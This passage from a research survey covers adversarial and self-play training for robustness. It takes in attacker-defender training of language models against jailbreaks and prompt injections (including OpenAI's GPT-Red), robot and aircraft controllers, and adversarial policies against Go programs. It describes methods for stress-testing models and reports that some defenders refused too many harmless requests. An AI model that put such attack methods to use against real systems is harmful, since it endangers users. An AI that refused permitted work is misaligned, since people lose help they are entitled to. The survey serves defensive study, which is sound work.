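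Paulus and colleagues also argue against a shared network because they consider a defender unsafe if it can write harmful attacks when given the right instructions. Liu and colleagues accept this risk in exchange for simpler training and lower memory use.

#### What the attacker can change in theory

In Paulus and colleagues' game, each player's reward includes a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. They also prove that if the defender could learn a separate reply to every possible prompt, its task would split into one small problem per prompt. The best reply to a prompt would then be the same whether the attacker sent it often or rarely, so the attacker could change which prompts the defender practises on but not what the ideal defender does.

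A language model reads the attack before it responds, whereas the robot had to choose how to lean before it knew where the wind would come from. In principle, a fixed attacker would therefore be enough if it occasionally sent every possible prompt. This weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that freezing either player makes the safe equilibrium unreachable.

Real defenders cannot practise on every prompt, and changing one reply alters others because all replies depend on the same weights. The separation also requires each prompt to have a single clear intent. If the same prompt could be harmful or harmless, the best reply would depend on how often the attacker used it for each purpose. Adaptation can still matter a great deal in practice, but mainly as a way to choose training prompts, much like hard-example mining.

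#### A rival's test of self-play

Paulus and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Liu and colleagues had published, using a different judge. The table compares its attack success rates, in per cent, with those of their own defender, which started from the same model. PAIR repeatedly rewrites an attack in ordinary language based on the model's replies, while GCG searches for character strings that need not be readable.

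| Test | Original model | Liu and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |

A competing group thus confirmed that self-play helps on three of the four fixed sets. It found no improvement on DAN, although Liu and colleagues had measured a fall from 39.0% to 22.2% with their own judge. Paulus and colleagues' defender was much more robust to readable attacks and about equally robust to GCG, which they had not tried to defend against.

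The change of reward does not explain all of this improvement. Paulus and colleagues also trained a version that scored each reply separately, as Liu and colleagues do, while keeping separate networks and the new reward. Its attack success was 14.9% on HarmBench, 22.3% on WildJailbreak and 31.7% on DAN, which is clearly better than self-play on WildJailbreak but only slightly better on the other two. The rest seems to come from other parts of the method.

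The results were also less favorable on a Llama model. The original model answered 98.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, while Paulus and colleagues' defender answered 69.9% and a self-play defender they trained with Liu and colleagues' code answered 72.8%. Some of the added safety on that model therefore came from refusing too much.

### When the attacker stops learning

Paulus and colleagues tested versions of their method with one part removed at a time, including one in which the attacker does not learn to attack. The table shows attack success rates (%) for the same Qwen model.

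| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Replies scored one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No averaging of recent weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Training the attacker helped on all three sets, and it halved attack success on WildJailbreak. But the defender trained against a fixed attacker still achieved 82% to 99% of the full method's improvement. Other choices, such as how to judge replies, mattered more. In the full method, a judge compares two replies and picks the better one, which Paulus and colleagues consider more reliable than scoring each reply separately. Switching to separate scores raised attack success much more than using a fixed attacker did.

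The last row shows, surprisingly, that without weight averaging, the method loses most of its benefit on WildJailbreak and DAN. In the full method, both models generate text from a running average of their recent weights, so each trains against an opponent that changes smoothly. Without the average, each model responds to the other's latest version at every step, and Paulus and colleagues suggest that the models then overfit to recent changes. In this experiment, slowing the two models' adaptation to each other improved the defender more than letting the attacker learn did.

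The comparison probably overstates what adaptation contributes, because the fixed attacker was weak. Paulus and colleagues had trained it only to produce attacks in the correct format, so their learning attacker was more skilled as well as more adaptive.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, report a similar comparison from OpenAI. They study *prompt injections*, which are messages designed to make a model follow instructions it should ignore. In the controlled runs, the defender has a rule from a high-priority source, such as keeping a number secret, and the attacker writes a lower-priority message meant to make it break the rule. A program checks who succeeded. The defender was a small model from the GPT-5 series, and they trained it against three attackers:

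- a frozen model that simply wrote attacks on request
- a frozen model that could try out attacks on the defender and revise them before submitting one
- an attacker that learned through self-play

The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust to direct injections absent from its training.

The frozen model with access to the defender could find the current defender's weak points by trial and error, so it adapted within each attempt even though its weights never changed. Its attacks still produced a less robust defender than the learning attacker's did. Learning across attempts evidently added something that probing alone did not. However, as in Paulus and colleagues' experiment, neither frozen model had been trained as an attacker.

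Microsoft's co-training study, *Learning to Attack and Defend*, measured how often attackers succeeded against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench with a single message. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters succeeded 33% of the time before training and 79.5% afterwards. Two models that had lost their tendency to refuse, but had not learned to attack, succeeded 14% and 25.5% of the time. Untrained attackers were thus far weaker opponents, and a defender could gain from facing a trained one even if that attacker never changed again.

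The same study trained a 7-billion-parameter defender against attackers of two sizes. With the larger attacker, attack success fell from 8.1% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak. A stronger attacker therefore seems to produce a stronger defender, but the share of harmless requests the defender answered also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%.

Attackers in these games are more often too weak than too strong. The adversary in the highway example was too strong, and it soon blocked the road, so the protagonist learned nothing. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the attacker is too weak if both language models start without adversarial training. Refusing a clumsy attack is easier than inventing a good one, so the defender soon wins almost every time and has little left to learn. The attacker is therefore trained alone before co-training begins. Average attack success on HarmBench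 over three runs was 4.9% with this step and 7.1% without it. On WildJailbreak it was 21.8% with the step and 32.1% without it, but the runs varied so widely that this difference could be chance.

The study also varied how often the two models took turns. Switching after every training step instead of every ten let each model respond sooner to the other but did not improve the defender. Average attack success was slightly higher on three of the four test sets and the same on the fourth, and all the differences were within the variation between runs. Together with the effect of averaging weights, this suggests that faster adaptation is not what makes a learning attacker useful.

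### Mode collapse

*Mode collapse* occurs when an attacker narrows to one or a few kinds of attack. Its optimiser reinforces attacks that have worked, so one that works slightly better can replace all the others. If the mutual-adaptation view is right, a defender that learns should prevent this.

As predicted, Liu and colleagues' attacker relied on a single tactic for most attacks only when the defender was frozen. Out of 35 tactics, the effective number in use, a measure that gives little weight to rare ones, was 1.9 against the frozen defender and 4.6 under self-play. By the end of training against the frozen defender, only about 60% of the attacker's rewritten requests kept the original intent, so some of its successes came from changing the request instead of disguising it.

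But when Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning before each turn, self-play produced less varied attacks than any other method, even though both roles were still learning. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the defender was still nearly as robust as with full self-play and more robust than with static training, with attack success of 4.7% on WildGuardTest and 8.2% on DAN. This counts somewhat against the view that varied attacks make a defender robust. On Llama, the same change had a clear drawback, as the defender answered only 53% of harmless requests that looked harmful.

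Wallace and colleagues found that self-play with a single defender often led to mode collapse. They also trained attackers against a fixed defender, and these became good at beating their own target but worse against others. To fix this, they trained the attacker against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single trick would work on all of them. In one test, they trained an attacker against nine defenders and then tried the attacks it had found for one defender on the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weakness.

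All nine of those defenders were frozen, so variety among them was enough to make the attacks varied. Vinitsky and colleagues found that variety among adversaries also helped the robots trained against them. Robots trained against one adversary failed against adversaries from other runs, while robots trained against three did not.

In Microsoft's study, the attacks became less varied during training even though the defender was learning too. The training method may be part of the cause. It has the attacker try the same request several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average, which favours whichever approach is slightly ahead. The study tested two remedies meant to keep the attacker's output random. One helped a little but was hard to tune. The other kept the choice of words random but left the dominant strategy in place, which is possible because an attacker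 can phrase the same strategy in many ways.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* proposes rewarding the attacker for strategies that differ from its earlier ones, or training it against a range of defenders. It also says that narrow attacks may have left its defender vulnerable. Attack success fell from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN. That explanation calls for caution, because in Liu and colleagues' experiment without private reasoning, the defender resisted DAN well even though the attacks were narrow.

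A learning defender therefore helps keep attacks varied in some experiments, but not reliably. Liu and colleagues, OpenAI and Microsoft used different models, training methods and amounts of computation, and no experiment has shown which of these differences explains why their results differed.

### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

Wallace and colleagues also checked whether their two learners were cycling through the same strategies. They saved both models throughout a self-play run and tested later attackers against earlier defenders. Later attackers were better at beating nearly all of them. An attacker that was cycling would have lost its ability to beat some old opponents.

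This is direct evidence that the attacker did not forget. The evidence about forgetting by the defender is less direct, but the defender's robustness to attacks outside the training set rose almost steadily, without the loss of earlier skills seen with the wind turbines. However, the defender's tasks were fairly simple and a program could check the result, so this run may have been steadier than most.

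OpenAI then scaled up the method to train an attacker, GPT-Red, with about as much computation as the company uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. The attacker was trained on many kinds of agent task, in which it could change one piece of outside content, such as an email or part of a web page. The project's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that the attacker found successful attacks on an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of scenarios from a public contest, compared with 13% for human attackers.

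OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate prompt injections for GPT-5.6 to train on. GPT-5.6 was neither GPT-Red's partner in that earlier training nor the defender in the controlled runs. Its robustness is therefore evidence about training against a skilled attacker that had stopped learning, not about two models adapting to each other.

OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out from training one dataset from each kind of task, and all tasks in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in each of these tests, and up to 89%.

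Other tests found much higher resistance. When GPT-Red devised new attacks for the contest scenarios, with access to the model it was attacking, fewer than 4% succeeded against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had originally written for the contest, after Wallace and colleagues corrected one grading error. Resistance rose most against attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

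The failure rates range from 0.05% to almost half because the tests use different attacks. The 0.05% rate is for direct injections from an attacker whose attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on, while the held-out tests deliberately use the strongest attacks or unfamiliar tasks. The higher rates are a better guide to what a determined attacker might achieve against the model alone, although a deployed system would have other safeguards.

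All these figures come from OpenAI, which built the attacker, the defender and most of the tests. It keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests that depend on it. The comparisons are also between successive releases, which differ in many ways besides their training against attacks. OpenAI reports no results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red, or with an attacker that kept learning, so the size of GPT-Red's contribution is unknown. OpenAI does report that it checked for unnecessary refusals and that the model's general abilities were unaffected.

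Even so, OpenAI's procedure suggests a way to combine the two approaches. Adaptation helped produce a skilled attacker, and the finished attacker then supplied training data for a different defender, whose reactions could not destabilise the attacker. OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in the same way for several releases, and it expects more robust models to help train stronger attackers. Attacker and defender still take turns improving, as in 2017, but each turn now lasts as long as it takes to develop a new model.

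## Whether robustness reaches beyond what the adversary could do

GPT-5.6 still failed on almost half of the attacks in the hardest of OpenAI's held-out tests. The attacks were new to GPT-5.6, but GPT-Red had written them, so they were within the adversary's disturbance set. A slippery floor or a late motor command may be outside that set, where the minimax bound doesn't apply. A researcher has to work out what the adversary could have done before testing whether a protagonist is robust to disturbances outside the set.

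### What an adversary can represent

An adversary that adds to the motor commands, like that of Vinitsky and colleagues, cannot imitate every change in a robot's physics. Hopper, for example, has three motors but can move in six independent ways, because it can bend three joints and its whole body can move forwards, rise and tilt. A heavier torso affects all six movements, but the adversary chooses only three numbers at each step. It might reproduce the effect of the extra mass on the joints and still get the motion of the whole body wrong.

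The limit on the adversary's strength narrows the set further. The 3 kg pendulum discussed earlier moves like the 1 kg one with two thirds of the motor's torque cancelled, plus a little drag. Vinitsky and colleagues limited their adversary to a quarter of the motor's maximum torque. Ignoring the drag, an adversary with that limit could imitate the 3 kg pendulum only while the motor used less than three eighths of its maximum torque. With the motor at full torque, it could imitate a mass of at most 1.33 kg.

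A designer can expand what the adversary is able to do by letting it change the physics directly, which Vinitsky and colleagues propose for later work. But the designer then has to list the masses, frictions and delays that might vary, a step Pinto and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Robust to a wrong coefficient, fragile to a delay

Robustness sometimes extends beyond the guarantee. In the one-variable system, the minimax feedback tolerated larger errors in the coefficient than the game guaranteed, but it performs worse than the ordinary feedback when there is a delay.

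Take $x' = 1.2x + u$ again, with no adversary, and suppose that each command takes effect one step late. The controller then responds to where the cart was one step ago:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t - k\,x_{t-1}.$$

For any $k$ above 0.36 the cart swings from side to side, and the size of the swing is multiplied by $\sqrt{k}$ at each step. The table compares the ordinary feedback, the minimax feedback and the feedback that overcorrected for its first adversary.

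| Feedback | Cost at a true coefficient of 1.7, no delay | Steps to halve an error, one-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| $-0.794x$ (ordinary) | 9.14 | 6 |
| $-0.946x$ (minimax) | 4.39 | 25 |
| $-1.036x$ (overreacted) | 3.71 | never, as the error grows |

Without the delay, all three more than halve an error in a single step. With the delay, their ranking reverses, and the controller that coped best with the wrong coefficient loses control of the cart. The forceful commands that helped with the wrong coefficient now arrive after the cart has started to return, so the cart overshoots. Making the adversary stronger makes this worse. With a penalty of 4 instead of 5, the equilibrium feedback takes about 290 steps to halve an error.

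A delay can also be written as a push. The late command differs from the intended one by

$$w_t = k\,(x_t - x_{t-1}),$$

and if the cart changes sides at every step, this is $2k$ times its distance from the mark, or 1.89 times for the minimax feedback. The game guarantees stability only for modelling errors with a gain of up to 0.447. The delay is more than four times too strong for that guarantee, although the minimax controller happens to remain stable.

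A designer who expected delays could have included them in the disturbance set, as Huang and colleagues did with their lunar lander. The example casts doubt only on the hope that training against one disturbance makes a controller robust in general.

### An aircraft with the wrong aerodynamics

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) claim that adversarial training prepares a controller for disturbances outside its training distribution. They simulated a 4.9 kg uncrewed aeroplane with a 2.1 m wingspan. The protagonist moves the elevator, ailerons, rudder and throttle to keep the aircraft on a looping path in wind.

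The adversary alters six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and turning moments. It therefore acts directly on quantities engineers are unsure of and avoids the problem with motor commands. Marquis and colleagues used flight data to limit how far and how fast each coefficient could change. The adversary can move a coefficient from one extreme to the other in three or four steps of 0.04 seconds.

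For comparison, they trained other controllers with random changes to the same coefficients, within the same limits. This is a better baseline than plain training because both groups train with wrong coefficients, and only the way of choosing them differs. They trained four controllers for each method and training length, and flew each one 1,000 times against a test adversary. That adversary had been trained against a conventional controller, so none of the learned controllers had encountered it in training.

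After 500 iterations, the adversarially trained controllers strayed from the path by 4.21 m on average, compared with 4.94 m for random training. Their largest error in a flight averaged 6.46 m, compared with 8.81 m for random training. On that measure, all four did better than any of the eight randomly trained controllers, including those trained for only 100 iterations. After 100 iterations, however, adversarial training gave the worst results of all, with an average error of 5.83 m.

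These are good results, but the test does not seem to have gone outside the disturbance set. The test adversary changed the same six coefficients, and Marquis and colleagues state no wider limits for it. The simulator also included wind, sensor noise and a delay of up to one step during training. The experiment therefore shows that the controllers could withstand an unfamiliar pattern of disturbances that the training adversary could have produced. Even within the set, it may understate the worst case, because an adversary trained against each controller separately could have done more damage. A test beyond the set might have doubled the limits or delayed the commands by several steps.

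Marquis and colleagues also trained a controller for 1,000 iterations, and it followed the path about twice as closely as the conventional one. They did not train a controller on random changes for that long, so this comparison cannot show what the adversary contributed. They warn against generalizing from their results and have not yet tested the controller in flight.

### Long, steady pushes

The aircraft's adversary could not change a coefficient arbitrarily fast. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, study limits of this kind in general. Their example is wind, which rarely blows hard from one direction and then from the opposite one an instant later. If $p_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, a standard adversary has to satisfy only the first of these conditions, and a *temporally coupled* one has to satisfy both:

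$$\|p_t\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \|p_{t+1} - p_t\| \le \bar\varepsilon.$$

Liang and colleagues usually set $\bar\varepsilon$ to a fifth of $\varepsilon$, so the adversary needs at least ten steps to go from a full push in one direction to a full push in the other. The second condition has no effect once $\bar\varepsilon$ reaches $2\varepsilon$.

Every coupled attack is also a legal standard attack, so the most damaging standard attack must do at least as much harm as the most damaging coupled one. A true minimax policy for the standard adversary would therefore do no worse under coupled attacks than under the worst standard attack. An earlier version of the paper, *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023), gives results for five simulated robots facing adversaries that falsify the robots' observations. The table shows the average reward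 under the most damaging attack of each kind. WocaR is an earlier method that estimates the worst case without training an adversary, and GRAD is Liang and colleagues' own method.

| Robot | WocaR, standard attack | WocaR, coupled attack | GRAD, standard attack | GRAD, coupled attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2570 | 2298 | 2899 | 2867 |
| Walker2d | 2715 | 2562 | 3108 | 2945 |
| HalfCheetah | 4225 | 4136 | 4447 | 4526 |
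| Ant | 3145 | 3046 | 3397 | 3519 |
| Humanoid | 2236 | 1974 | 2787 | 2864 |

On all five robots, WocaR did worse against the attacker with less freedom. The standard attackers could have made the same attacks, so they must have failed to find them. Liang and colleagues suggest that narrowing the choice at each step makes a damaging attack easier to learn. An adversary limited only at each step is allowed to push steadily in one direction, but it may never learn to. A protagonist trained against it can then be fragile to a steady push well inside the disturbance set.

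GRAD keeps every protagonist and adversary it has trained. It records how each protagonist does against each adversary, treats the resulting table as a small game, and finds its equilibrium, which is a mixture of policies on each side. It then trains a new protagonist against the mixture of adversaries and a new adversary against the mixture of protagonists, and adds both to the collection. Liang and colleagues prove that this converges to an approximate equilibrium when episodes have a fixed length and there are finitely many actions, so the proof does not cover robots with continuous controls.

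Training against coupled attacks was not enough by itself. Another method also trained against them, but it used ordinary turn-taking and kept no collection of old opponents. It scored 1462 on Humanoid under coupled attacks, about half of GRAD's 2864, and was the weakest of the three methods on every robot. Liang and colleagues think its turns were too short for either learner to find a good response. GRAD may also have benefited from its collection, which would fit the variety view.

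GRAD's results under standard attacks are some of the better evidence that robustness can reach beyond the disturbance set. Its training adversary could not reverse a perturbation abruptly, but a standard attacker can. GRAD still earned 5% to 25% more reward than WocaR, which was designed for standard attacks. However, these attacks went only slightly outside the set, because each false reading had the same maximum size as in training. The standard attackers had also already missed some damaging attacks on WocaR.

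Liang and colleagues tested a larger departure from training. They trained GRAD against small changes to the motor commands, then replaced up to a fifth of the commands with random ones. GRAD performed better than the two methods of Tessler and colleagues, one of which trains against an adversary that replaces actions in this way. Some of GRAD's advantage may come from better learning in general, since in the earlier version of the paper a variant of Tessler and colleagues' method earned 8% to 13% less reward than GRAD even with no attack.

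For each method, all these figures come from the training run with median robustness out of ten. The published spreads cover only differences between episodes of that run, so it is hard to tell how much the results would vary across training runs.

### Attackers weaker than the worst case

A protagonist can also meet a milder adversary than the one it trained for. The minimax bound still holds, but the policy may be needlessly cautious. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) address this by training several policies and letting the robot choose among them after deployment.

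Suppose four walkers earn these rewards:

| Walker | No attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 100 | 20 |
| Careful | 70 | 60 |
| Clumsy | 60 | 30 |
| Middling | 80 | 38 |

The clumsy walker is redundant because the careful one beats it in both conditions. The middling walker is also redundant, because choosing between the bold and careful walkers with a coin toss does at least as well in both conditions, earning an average of 85 with no attack and 40 under a strong one. A policy is *non-dominated* if no such mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. Here the designer needs to keep only the bold and careful walkers.

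Training builds the set one policy at a time. Each new policy trains together with an attacker, and both try to maximize the gap between the new policy's reward and that of the best policy already in the set. Much like the regret-seeking adversary on the highway, the attacker looks for conditions in which the existing policies leave the most room for improvement, instead of trying to make the protagonist fail.

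After deployment, the robot picks a policy at random for each episode and shifts the odds towards those that have earned more. If there are $K$ policies, each episode has $H$ steps, and each step earns between 0 and 1, then after $T$ episodes the robot's expected average reward falls short of the best policy in the set by at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}}.$$

With five policies, this is 57% of the highest possible reward after 100 episodes and 20% after 800. In experiments the robot learned faster than the bound guarantees and identified the best policy within 800 episodes, but that is still a lot of falls for a real robot. Most of this literature measures zero-shot robustness, whereas here the robot learns from the new conditions.

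Liu, Deng and colleagues tested sets of five policies against attackers that falsified the robot's observations. On Walker2d, their method scored 6319 with no attack and 5803 under the most damaging of four attacks, compared with 4156 and 2722 for WocaR. On Ant, the worst result rose from 3164 to 4312. The small gains in the worst result on Hopper and HalfCheetah could be due to chance. Training took about twice as long as with the earlier methods.

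A small set of policies is not always enough. Liu, Deng and colleagues construct a task with only two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than $2^H$ policies does badly against some attacker, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. For 20 steps, that is more than a million policies. The robot tasks were much easier, and three policies did better than the rival methods against one strong attacker.

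All the attackers in these experiments stayed within the training limits, but the guarantee for the method of choosing among policies requires only that rewards fall within a known range. The method should therefore also lead the robot to whichever of its policies works best on a slippery floor. All of them may work badly there, but a varied set at least gives the robot different policies to try.

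### Opponents that win by playing strangely

In a two-player game, the opponent's moves are the disturbance, and the rules define exactly which moves it can make. A protagonist can still fail against moves it has rarely seen. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied simulated humanoid robots that had become skilled at zero-sum games through self-play. They froze one robot's policy and trained opponents to beat it. These opponents won reliably, although their movements looked random and uncoordinated. They also caused very different activity in the frozen robot's network than a normal opponent did.

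Further training protected the victim against one such opponent, but Gleave and colleagues could then train another that beat the retrained victim. The victim had learned to resist one particular opponent but still had the weakness that made such opponents possible.

These robots were not especially skilled, which might have explained the failure. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, ruled that out by attacking KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. Their adversary won more than 97% of its games. It played badly enough that amateurs could beat it, but it led KataGo into serious blunders. Most successful attacks since then have exploited the same general weakness, which is that the program misjudges groups of stones that form a ring.

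In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already adopted the first, adding hand-written positions based on the attack to the program's training. The second was nine rounds of adversarial training, in which the program learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat the program. The third was a program trained with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the usual design was to blame.

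The table gives the results against new adversaries. KataGo considers many possible continuations before each move, and it plays better the more it considers. It is already superhuman with well under 512 continuations per move.

| Defence | Continuations per move | Games the new adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
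| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacks often took little computation. The adversary in the first row used 6% as much as KataGo's own training, and the one in the third row used less than 5%. The defences still made attacks harder, and the adversary in the third row won only 4% of games when the program considered 4,096 continuations.

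The nine rounds are the closest match to the training loop discussed throughout. Forgetting is a common problem in that loop, and the turbine controllers lost old skills, but this program could usually beat every earlier adversary when given enough search. It still failed against new variations on the same weakness. Human players find such variations barely different from one another, but the program had apparently learned to defend against each one separately.

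Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make the program fully robust. But over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. The researchers also suspect that self-play is partly responsible for the program's vulnerability, since a program that only ever plays itself may never explore such positions.

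These adversaries all played legal moves, so none went beyond the disturbance set. If a protagonist can fail so badly inside the set, it would be unwise to count on robustness outside it. People who build robots can fairly reply that a slippery floor is not designed to exploit their controller's weakest point. Such a disturbance may be much easier to withstand than an opponent trained to defeat the controller, so the Go results are more relevant to security against attackers than to physical disturbances like changes in friction. Language models do face deliberate attackers, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training).

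### Building a convincing test

A protagonist close to its minimax bound may still fail under disturbances outside the disturbance set. Good results outside the set also do not rule out a weakness within it, so a convincing experiment has to test the protagonist both inside and outside the set.

1. Before training, write down what the adversary controls and how strong it can be. Then choose some disturbance types to hold out. For a walker whose adversary pushes on the feet, these could be late motor commands, false joint readings and a long push on the torso.
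2. Check whether the adversary could imitate each of them. In a simulator, the designer can advance the altered robot by one step, then search for an adversary action that gives the original robot the same next state. If the closest match is nearly exact in most states, the disturbance is probably inside the set.
3. Train the protagonist and the baselines with the same amount of experience. Choose settings such as the learning rate on separate validation conditions, as Vinitsky and colleagues did.
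4. Freeze the protagonist and train new adversaries against it from several starting points. Report the most damaging one.
5. Run the held-out disturbances at increasing strengths, without changing the protagonist afterwards.

The baselines should include random disturbances applied through the adversary's controls and within its limits, as in the aircraft study, and the results should include nominal performance.

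In the fourth step, adversaries saved from the protagonist's own training cannot replace new ones. The Go program beat nearly all of its old opponents but lost to a new one. Training only a few new adversaries also risks missing a serious weakness. If a third of training runs would find it, four runs would all miss it about 20% of the time, and ten runs about 2% of the time. Researchers should also report how much computation the adversaries used, as Tseng and colleagues do, since a defence that withstands an attack using little computation may fail against one using much more.

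Comparing adversaries with different limits is another check. If a more tightly limited adversary does more damage, as the coupled attackers did to WocaR, the less limited one has not found the worst case and needs more training or a better method.

Increasing the strength gradually in the fifth step shows where robustness ends. CoDRA's double pendulum, for example, usually stayed up under a steady force within its adversary's limit and usually fell when the force was just above that limit. The individual results matter as well as the average. In Hopper, training against three adversaries nearly matched domain randomisation on average but did far worse on three of the eight held-out tests.

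In the one-variable system, the minimax controller does better than the ordinary one both against a new best-responding adversary and at a true coefficient of 1.7. The held-out delay shows that it is not more robust in general, which a designer who ran only the first two tests would miss. The designer could then add delays to the adversary's powers and train again, but would have to choose a new held-out disturbance for the next test.
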